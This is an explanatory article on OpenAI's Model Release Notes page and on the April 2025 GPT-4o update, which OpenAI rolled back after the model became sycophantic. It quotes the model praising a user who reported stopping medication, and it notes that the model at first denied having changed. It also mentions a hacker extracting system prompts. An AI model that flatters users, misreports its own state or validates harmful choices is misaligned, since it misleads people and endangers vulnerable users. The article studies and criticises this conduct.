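# OpenAI's Model Release Notes for ChatGPT and the April 2025 GPT-4o Rollback

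## What are the Model Release Notes, and what do they record?

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are a public page in the company's Help Center that lists changes to its models, mainly those that answer people in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The newest entries come first, and nearly all are dated. The oldest, from 18 July 2024, introduces a small model called GPT-4o mini. By 22 August 2026 the page had 47 entries. In April 2025, OpenAI described an update to its model GPT-4o there in three positive sentences, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter its users.

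### One name, several models

ChatGPT users need such a page because a model's name does not tell them which version they are using. OpenAI releases a model and some months later serves a different version under the same name. Each fixed version is called a snapshot and has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in its post of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The release notes have six update entries for the same period, so OpenAI presumably considered one of them minor. OpenAI has continued to update models this way. GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, was released on 5 May 2026, got a new style a few weeks later and then changed again, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s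 most-used model works again, details here*.

The chat window looks the same after such a swap. A user may suspect a change from the answers, but answers vary between attempts anyway, and asking the model is not much use. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reports that GPT-4o, when asked just after the April 2025 update, at first denied that it had changed.

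Developers, who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (the API), are often better off, because they can request a snapshot by its date and keep using it. This does not work for every model. The API name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. Its documentation page, OpenAI's *chat-latest*, recommends snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model", but the only snapshot it lists is chat-latest itself. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for dated snapshots of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour would not shift after researchers had published results based on it.

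A new snapshot usually comes out of post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. According to OpenAI's May 2025 post, the company first fine-tunes the base model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI rates them with a set of scores called reward signals, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The choice and weighting of reward signals shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and combines them into one candidate. If the candidate does well in the company's own evaluations, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version.

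OpenAI can also change a model's behaviour without training, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. The same snapshot can therefore start to sound different.

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what pleased them at the expense of truth or their own interests. Flattery is the obvious form, but in its May 2025 post OpenAI also counted validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled back the update and returned to serving an earlier snapshot of the model.

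Two other kinds of OpenAI document are often mentioned alongside the release notes. The Model Spec publicly describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes it as the starting point for shaping them. A system card is a longer report on a model's safety testing, which OpenAI publishes with major launches. For example, the system card for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 covers the training data and includes tests of how the models behave with users under 18, while a release note on a comparable change might be two sentences long.

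### What the entries contain

The 47 entries in the copy of 22 August 2026 fall into seven kinds. The counts are approximate because some entries fit more than one kind.

| Kind of entry | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of a model, or of a feature built on one | 22 | GPT-4.5 becomes available to Pro subscribers as a research preview (27 February 2025) |
| Update to an existing model | 12 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" (16 March 2026) |
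| Retirement | 4 | The GPT-5.1 models leave ChatGPT (11 March 2026) |
| Model Spec revision | 4 | OpenAI adds principles for users aged 13 to 17 (18 December 2025) |
| System prompt change | 2 | GPT-5.2 Instant gets a more conversational default personality (22 January 2026) |
| Rollback | 2 | OpenAI withdraws an o4-mini snapshot less than a week old (6 June 2025) |
| Settings change | 1 | OpenAI restores the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking (4 February 2026) |

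The headings don't reliably show which of these kinds of entry follows. OpenAI titled both rollbacks "Update to" followed by the model's name, so anyone skimming the page for withdrawn models would miss them. The first entry for GPT-5.3 Instant also has "Update" in its title, although it introduces the model. The retirement of GPT-4o appears twice, first when OpenAI set the date and again when it took effect. OpenAI also put the name GPT-5-Codex-Max in the heading of a November 2025 entry about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the error was still there nine months later.

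Only one entry records a settings change, which involved neither new weights nor a new system prompt. Some of OpenAI's models reason for a while before they answer, and paying users can choose how long. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the options, Standard and Light, after observing that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended option by accident, so users who had chosen it got less thinking time for 25 days, until OpenAI fixed the mistake on 4 February.

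A typical entry has a date and a short account of what has improved, though the launch entries for GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex-Mini are undated. Launch entries usually name the subscription plans that get the model, but only three of the twelve update entries name a plan. In a representative entry, dated 28 May 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 Instant was now easier to read, more natural in everyday conversation and less likely to give long or bullet-heavy answers. It added that the canvas editing tool would no longer work with the model.

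The update entries contain very little that an outsider could check. None of the twelve includes a test score. The closest is the GPT-4o entry of 29 January 2025, in which OpenAI reported gains on several named academic benchmarks without giving the figures. Launch entries are somewhat more detailed. In the o3-mini entry, for example, OpenAI reported that expert evaluators preferred the model's answers to those of the older o1-mini 56% of the time, and the o3-pro entry includes charts.

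Snapshot names are just as scarce. Only the GPT-4o update of 27 March 2025 has one, "chatgpt-4o-latest", and OpenAI moves that label from version to version. A few entries include a fact about training, but most do not. The January 2025 entry gives June 2024 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, which had previously ended in November 2023. In October 2025, OpenAI mentioned that mental health experts had guided an update to GPT-5 Instant. The least detailed entry, from 5 November 2024, is a single sentence about which users had received a new GPT-4o mini, and it does not describe what was new. In August 2024, OpenAI had admitted that it could not yet explain exactly how another update had changed the model's answers.

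### OpenAI's other logs

OpenAI keeps several other public lists of changes. The one most likely to be confused with the Model Release Notes is the *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate Help Center page about the product rather than the models. Its entries for October 2026 include a way to hide selected chats behind a PIN and the option to pay by MoMo in Vietnam. It also covers some model launches. For example, the entry for 7 October 2026 introduces GPT-6 to ChatGPT and lists which variant each plan receives.

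OpenAI's *Changelog*, which is for programmers, covers the API in much more technical detail, including prices and the exact names to use in code. For ordinary users, the useful entries are those for chat-latest, which show when the model behind ChatGPT changed. OpenAI logged such changes on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. The entries are worded almost identically, and none describes how the new model behaves. A user who thought ChatGPT had become colder in the last week of June could confirm from the changelog that OpenAI had replaced the model, but would learn nothing about its tone.

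By November 2026 there was also a combined list on OpenAI's main website, where ChatGPT and API items appear together with a label for each. The Romanian version, OpenAI's *Note de lansare*, has a shopping wallet for ChatGPT alongside an image classifier for the API. The Filipino version, OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, includes the coming retirement of two older voice modes. (The status label there is a literal translation of "sunset", the kind that happens in the evening.)

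The Model Release Notes are still the place to start when looking for a change in ChatGPT's tone. Most of their update entries deal at least partly with style, and they include the personality change of January 2026. But a missing entry doesn't mean that the tone stayed the same. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in a separate post a GPT-5.6 update that would make ChatGPT's tone more consistent, and the copy of the release notes stored on 22 August has no entry for it.

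What each list covers may also be changing. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party feed that appears to track the page, lists ten further entries between 14 October and 24 November 2026. Four concern only the API, which the page had rarely covered before.

### Edits without a trace

A dated entry may include text that OpenAI added later, so it may not show what OpenAI told its users on that day. The entry on the GPT-4o rollback is dated 29 April 2025 but links to the longer post about sycophancy, which OpenAI published on 2 May. OpenAI therefore wrote at least part of the entry three or more days after its date, and the entry does not note the addition. Similarly, in the entry on thinking time, the paragraph under 10 January 2026 mentions the repair of 4 February.

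Stored copies of OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that OpenAI edits old entries without marking the changes. The copy from 17 June 2026 has 45 entries, and the one from 22 August has the same 45 plus two new ones, with slight differences in three of the old entries. OpenAI changed "offer you to switch" to "offer you the option to switch" in the GPT-5-Codex-Mini entry, removed a stray comma from the entry on the o4-mini rollback, and added a missing space between two sentences in the o3-mini entry, which was by then well over a year old. None of these edits changes the meaning.

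The line at the top of the page showing when it was last updated is of little help. In the June copy it reads "Updated: yesterday", although the newest entry was then almost three weeks old. Somebody at OpenAI had evidently changed the page around 16 June, but readers could not tell what the change was.

OpenAI may have made a larger revision in November 2026. Releasebot recorded an entry on GPT-6.2 dated 18 November, and a day later it recorded a differently worded entry on the same models, dated 17 November. The changelog also lists the release under 17 November, so OpenAI probably corrected the date and rewrote the text. Alternatively, both entries may have been on the page at the same time for a while.

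OpenAI does mark revisions in other places. The GPT-5.5 system card (OpenAI, 2026) gives the date of its update, 24 April 2026, and the reason, to cover safeguards for the API. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026), has a similar dated note at the top. Anyone who wants to know what an entry on the release notes page originally said has to find a copy from the time. BGR quoted the entry for the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 in full within days, and the wording is identical in both 2026 copies, down to the closing "we hope you agree!"

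## What went wrong with the April 2025 GPT-4o update?

OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 GPT-4o update after about four days. It had trained the new version partly on users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers, which can favour flattery, and it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model was off, but OpenAI released it because a trial among users had gone well.

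### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), by Saturday Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering heavily) and promised a fix.

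Users spent the weekend posting examples. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

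Examples like these don't show how often the model behaved this way, since people share the most striking ones and some users were baiting it. But it also behaved this way in ordinary work. Fortune reporter Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, recalls asking for feedback on ideas for an outline and being told that the material was "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed the praise at first, but then wondered whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea.

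By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday 28 April it began the rollback, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version first, and Altman said on Tuesday that paying users would have it later that day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI published a short explanation late on 29 April. The company published a much fuller one on 2 May.

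For a time, the system prompt seemed to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". The hacker Pliny the Liberator had extracted the prompts from before and after the fix, and Willison (2025) compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

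Willison, a software developer, later added that OpenAI had ruled out the "vibe" phrase as the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI used the new prompt as a stopgap while it replaced the model. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive whom The Decoder cites, suggested that a prompt could not fully fix the problem because once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that an instruction not to be sycophantic might only teach the model to avoid it "when it'll be obvious".

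### How training produced the flattery

In its brief first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This suggests why flattery could do well in a quick rating but annoy people within days. The 2 May post also describes a mechanism.

The problem concerns the weighted reward signals that OpenAI uses in reinforcement learning, after supervised fine-tuning. These signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

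For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user may press it for a correct answer or for a pleasing one. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. It believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

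Suppose, for example, that a user shares a short story and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. The model writes two answers, a candid one saying that the ending needs work and a flattering one saying that the story is brilliant. The primary signal scores the candid answer higher, while the signal from user ratings scores the flattering one higher. The total score is a weighted average of the two. OpenAI did not publish its real scores or weights.

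| Answer | Primary signal | User-ratings signal | Total with ratings at 20% | Total with ratings at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

On the primary signal alone, the candid answer scores 0.8 and the flattering answer scores 0.6. The candid answer still wins when user ratings make up 20% of the total, but the flattering answer wins at 40%. With these numbers, the order flips once the ratings' weight exceeds about 29%. The primary signal is unchanged but counts for less, and over many such comparisons the model learns to flatter.

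In the same example, testing each change separately could miss the problem. If two changes each shifted 20% of the weight towards signals that score the answers the way user ratings do, each would look harmless alone, but together they would reverse the result. Similarly, OpenAI said the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and that each change "had looked beneficial individually". It's unclear whether those other changes affected the reward signals or made the model more sycophantic in some other way.

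OpenAI called this account an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Willison had been suspicious of memory and concluded that it might have contributed, though it was not definitively the cause. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that memory would at least make flattery more effective, because the model could tailor it to what a particular user wanted to hear.

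The employees who spoke to the Times were more definite. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams met on the Monday in an improvised war room, reviewed the components of the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits OpenAI's explanation but leaves out the possible contribution of the other changes.

OpenAI's two posts differ on how new the use of ratings was. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it called the ratings an "additional reward signal" introduced in this update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the data this way before, despite collecting it for a couple of years. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly, such as to choose training examples, but OpenAI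 doesn't confirm this in either post.

The mechanism is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that the 2 May post had too little detail to show whether this was a slip in deployment or a "five alarm fire". Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had explained its decision to launch quite well, but the origin of the behaviour much less well. That seems fair, since the post names one new reward signal but gives no weights.

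### How the update passed review

OpenAI described four main checks that a ChatGPT update goes through before launch. None was designed to measure sycophancy.

Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts that cover maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The April update's results generally looked good, including on behaviour. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious use and on high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. A model that called an ordinary user's bad plan brilliant could easily pass the malicious-use tests. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to decide on launches.

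The A/B test results were encouraging. In the remaining check, which staff call a "vibe check", OpenAI's own experts talked with the model, and some reported that it felt slightly off.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe much of what happened between these checks. They and their colleagues at the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, and OpenAI narrowed them to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A candidate that staff came to call HH did best in A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees. By then, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

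Then HH went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, according to three employees, but OpenAI still released HH.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2 May post, which said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" and that some testers had been more concerned about tone and style. The statement about sycophancy could mean that OpenAI never asked testers to look for it, which is how The Batch, an AI newsletter, understood it in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. That reading is compatible with the Times account, since the team could have noticed the problem without being asked. If OpenAI meant that no tester raised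 sycophancy, the two accounts conflict. Under either reading, OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" makes the warning sound vaguer than the employees remembered it.

OpenAI admitted that launching had been "the wrong call". It had A/B test results from real users to support the launch, and only the expert testers' impressions against it. But the A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and a sycophantic model is by definition good at being liked, so more data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Mowshowitz argued that the expert testers should have a veto, or at least that OpenAI should not launch a model until it knows why they are uneasy. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a launch.

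A dedicated test for sycophancy would have given the testers a quantitative result of their own. Anthropic, a competitor, had built one in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process. Adler told Goldman that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model with goals so clearly different from the ones the company wanted for it.

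Georgetown Law places the update in a wider pattern of weakened safety work at OpenAI. It cites departures from the company's safety teams and a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the launch, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. The cuts may help explain why no sycophancy test was ready, but they don't explain the decision to launch, because the vibe check had already revealed the problem.

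### What the rollback restored

OpenAI wrote only that it had returned to the "previous" version of GPT-4o. Two more specific accounts disagree about which version that was.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March that staff called GG. OpenAI did not want to go back any further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. In *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, The Batch instead identifies the restored version as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot from November 2024.

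The Times account is much more likely to be right. It rests on interviews with employees and includes a reason for the choice. It also fits the word "previous", since the *Model Release Notes* list no GPT-4o updates between 27 March 2025 and the April one. Returning to the November version would also have undone the January update. The Batch cites no source for its claim. The name it uses looks like a dated API snapshot, so the newsletter may have inferred the version from what was available to developers, which may not have been what ChatGPT was running.

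The difference matters because GG was also sycophantic. On the Sunday before the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as BGR reported. Those updates were HH and GG. If the Times is right, OpenAI withdrew the more extreme version and replaced it, for hundreds of millions of people, with one that its chief executive had just criticised for the same fault. OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced responses", which may be true compared with HH.

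In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, published on 8 May, Adler (2025) drew on experience of leading OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code. Adler agreed that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy but wondered what such tests would have shown, and whether preventing this kind of misbehaviour might be "way harder than today's world can manage". The worry is reasonable, because a rollback replaces one set of weights with another, and nobody can tell how much has improved without measuring both.

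Later research suggests that GPT-4o remained more sycophantic than its successor, GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested the two models in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using both the API and the ordinary chat interface. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every conversation. In the chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. The study did not compare HH with GG, so it can't show how much the rollback helped. It also found large differences between the API and the chat interface, so a model can look better or worse in automated API tests than it does to people using ChatGPT.

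### Reported harms

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found almost 50 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine went to hospital. The reporters did not attribute the cases to the April update, and the dates make it an unlikely cause of many of them. HH was available for less than a week, while some people were caught up in these conversations for weeks or months that spring and summer. Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving strange emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and died by suicide in April. His parents later sued OpenAI.

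The Georgetown Law brief that covers the update also describes other cases. In one, ChatGPT told a man who suspected that he was living in a false reality to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication. The brief lists these cases as examples of what sycophancy can do in general, not as results of the April launch.

It is hard to say how much harm the flattery caused, even for ChatGPT as a whole. Mental health professionals told the Times that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable, and some of those people might have had a crisis anyway. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. The figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT had made worse.

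There is little evidence about the April update itself. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Connor Leahy, who said he received at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email as usual when the update arrived. This is consistent with the update encouraging grand ideas, but Leahy called it purely anecdotal.

OpenAI acknowledged that the model's behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but did not report that the update had injured anyone. It wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Georgetown Law asked whether and how the company had told people who received the updated model's answers about those concerns.

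## Why did the notes say so little?

OpenAI has never fully explained why the notes said so little. It said it had expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", and an employee had argued the year before that developers often can't predict what training will produce. Neither explains the gaps in the 25 April 2025 entry, because OpenAI already knew most of the missing facts when it launched the update.

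### The entry and the post-mortem

In the entry's first sentence, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had become better at deciding when to save memories and at solving problems in STEM (science, technology, engineering and maths). In the second, it described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The third gives the company's opinion that GPT-4o now felt more intuitive and effective.

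A week later, in its post of 2 May, OpenAI described the same update very differently.

| Subject | Entry of 25 April | Post of 2 May | When OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Better timing of saved memories | One of the changes; memory sometimes worsened sycophancy | The change at launch; the effect at an unstated date |
| STEM | Better problem-solving | Not listed | At launch |
| Training data | Nothing | Fresher data | At launch |
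| User ratings | Nothing | A new reward signal | At launch |
| Tests | Nothing | Good evaluations and A/B results, but no test for sycophancy | At launch |
| Testers' doubts | Nothing | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | At launch |
| Tone | "Subtle changes" | "Noticeably more sycophantic" | By the Sunday after launch, according to OpenAI |
| Combined effect | Nothing | The changes together weakened the main check on sycophancy | After the rollback |

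Memory is the only specific change that appears in both texts. OpenAI could not have described the combined effect on 25 April because it had not yet worked it out. By its own account, it had not recognised the sycophancy either, although its Model Behavior team had reportedly discussed it. The entry could have included everything else, even the lack of a test for sycophancy, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and could have noticed that it wasn't measuring it.

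OpenAI said it did not announce the update proactively because it expected the changes to be subtle. It separately admitted that the release notes had lacked information, but gave no reason. Its staff did not treat the update as minor on release day. Altman promoted it on X, and McLaughlin called the new model "super engaging", as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported. OpenAI had not yet published its notes when Neowin's article appeared, so employees' personal accounts were the first source of information.

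Before the post-mortem came out, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called the notes not very helpful in *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*. Lambert guessed that scores on academic benchmarks had barely moved, while internal measures such as user retention had improved notably. The Times's interviews with employees later confirmed the guess about retention.

Lambert attributed the thin notes to OpenAI having become a product company, since most ChatGPT users don't need documentation of what has changed in the model. Those who do are a minority who follow AI to prevent harm, he argued. This may be part of the reason, but OpenAI was just as much a product company in January and March 2025, when it wrote considerably longer entries. Haste may also have contributed, since McLaughlin said OpenAI had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o line so quickly.

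### An older complaint

Developers had been asking for better notes for almost two years. In July 2023, a year before the oldest entry on OpenAI's page, Willison (2023) wrote in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* that he doubted GPT-4 was getting worse but thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here". He asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months.

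The release notes page did not end unannounced model changes. On 12 August 2024, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that a new GPT-4o model had been in use "since last week". According to VentureBeat, users had already noticed a difference, and some speculated that the model had a new way of reasoning step by step. VentureBeat repeated this speculation in a headline, then corrected it after OpenAI denied the claim.

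OpenAI added its entry after the post on X. The entry began with "Bug fixes and performance improvements", in quotation marks, as a joke about the usual notes for app updates. OpenAI then wrote that users tended to prefer the new version. It said it would have liked to describe exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still an area of research. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a surprise update* (2024) complained that the entry gave little information and that users would "just have to trust it".

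The entry's date is also misleading. OpenAI dated it 12 August, the day of the announcement, although the model had been live for about a week. Someone who noticed a change on 8 August and later checked the notes would find no entry for that day.

By January 2025 OpenAI was able to be more specific. The 29 January entry lists a new cutoff for GPT-4o's training data and, as a separate item, "increased emoji usage". OpenAI warned that the model was now a bit more enthusiastic with emoji, particularly if the user was too, and asked for opinions. This was a small change in personality, but some people would dislike it and anyone could check it. In the next GPT-4o entry, dated 27 March, OpenAI reported that the model now used fewer emoji.

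Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, objected that the release notes for a significant upgrade in March were "limited to a single tweet", which had four bullet points. However, stored copies of the release notes page include a March entry with several paragraphs on coding, instruction-following and style, and the API label under which developers could try the model. Willison was writing just after the tweet, so OpenAI may not have published the entry yet, as had happened in August and would happen again in April. Willison had also checked the API changelog, but its latest item was a week old. The complaint is therefore fair about where and when OpenAI released the information, but less fair about how much it eventually provided.

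A longer entry did not guarantee a warning either. Altman later criticised the March update, among others, as sycophantic, but its entry doesn't mention flattery. OpenAI wrote instead that early testers found the model better at understanding what they meant.

### Could OpenAI have written more?

Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave the best defence of short notes in a comment of 3 August 2024, quoted in Willison (2024). He wrote that training a model can be "more discovery than invention" and that developers often don't know exactly what will come out. He said OpenAI had long wanted to publish notes on how each model differed but did not want to "give false confidence with a shallow story".

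Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimated that OpenAI's pre-release checks produce hundreds of signals, but argued that the company had no measurement that would have shown what was wrong with this model. If so, OpenAI had no such result to report in the notes. Lambert also rejected the theory that OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose, which was popular among some well-respected colleagues.

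However, Sanders's argument supports admitting uncertainty, as OpenAI did in August 2024. It doesn't justify entries like the one from April 2025, in which OpenAI told users that the model was better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. That was the kind of shallow story Sanders wanted to avoid, and it gave false confidence.

Much of the missing information did not depend on understanding the model. For example, OpenAI could have named the snapshot, which its staff already called HH. Lambert wanted an official identifier but had to use "GPT-4o-new".

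OpenAI could also have listed the kinds of training changes it made. Outsiders might then have recognised the risk in the new reward signal. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT work this way.

Finally, OpenAI knew which tests it had run and what its testers had said. It could have written something like this:

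> This update adds a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, uses fresher data and changes how the model handles memory. It did well in our standard evaluations and in a trial with users, but we did not test for sycophancy, and some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

This invented note is slightly shorter than the real entry. It contains no prediction about how the model would behave, so it would have been accurate even though OpenAI misjudged the update.

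OpenAI published all of these facts itself a week later, so they can't have been very valuable secrets. That weakens the objection a company might make that such details help its competitors, though Lambert, who favours openness, accepts that most of the drawbacks of transparency are competitive. The sentence about the testers would have been more awkward to include, since few companies want to launch a product while reporting that their own experts are uneasy about it. Having to write it might have made OpenAI reconsider the launch.

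System prompts are even easier to document, because a company can publish the text itself. Willison (2025) wanted OpenAI to publish its prompts, as Anthropic does, so that people would not need tricks to extract them from ChatGPT. Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was still the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat products, with an archive going back to July 2024.

In the *Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz called it "maddening" that every couple of months OpenAI announced a smarter model with a better personality, kept the old name and would not explain what had changed. When OpenAI promised to do better, Willison wrote that "we are finally going to get release notes". OpenAI's release notes page had existed for more than nine months by then, but Willison evidently did not consider it real release notes.

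### Measuring changes from outside

Research gave some support to OpenAI's claim that behaviour is hard to describe, but it also showed that useful descriptions were possible. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions through the API. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated these figures.

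The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version was checking for divisors. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the study offered no evidence that it had become less capable.

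Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own and tested eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on the number test still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version nearly always answered "composite", and a model that always did so would score about the same. The March version probably scored higher than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test because the new composites included easy cases, such as even numbers, that their test left out.

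Some of the other changes were easier to interpret. GPT-4 answered nearly 98% of opinion-poll questions in March but only 22% in June, often because it now declined to give an opinion. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March.

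The first prime-number result shows that Sanders had reason to worry about shallow stories. But one line in the release notes could have described the formatting change, and developers would have known why their software had stopped working.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) later measured differences of this sort between versions of GPT-4o, testing whether answers met various requirements, including ones that the prompt had left unstated. The August 2024 snapshot was 48% less likely than the May one to produce answers that were easy to skim. The August snapshot was made for the API and was not the model that ChatGPT used, but it came out in the same month that OpenAI described such measurements as a research problem.

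Outsiders can also detect changes a company has not announced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method that requests a single token (a word or part of one) from a model and records the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens. A shift in these probabilities suggests that the model has changed. The researchers checked 189 API services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and detected 37 changes. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same.

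The method can't replace release notes, because it detects a change but doesn't show how the change affects the answers. It also needs probabilities that ChatGPT's chat window doesn't show. *You've Changed* (2025) presents another detector, which works from the generated text alone, but still recommends that providers document their changes.

### Other companies and the law

OpenAI's rivals were not much better. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that offer models through an API. Eight had a changelog, but only three or four described how the behaviour of existing models had changed (the paper's text and scoring code give different counts). Only two flagged changes relevant to safety. None of the seven with a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

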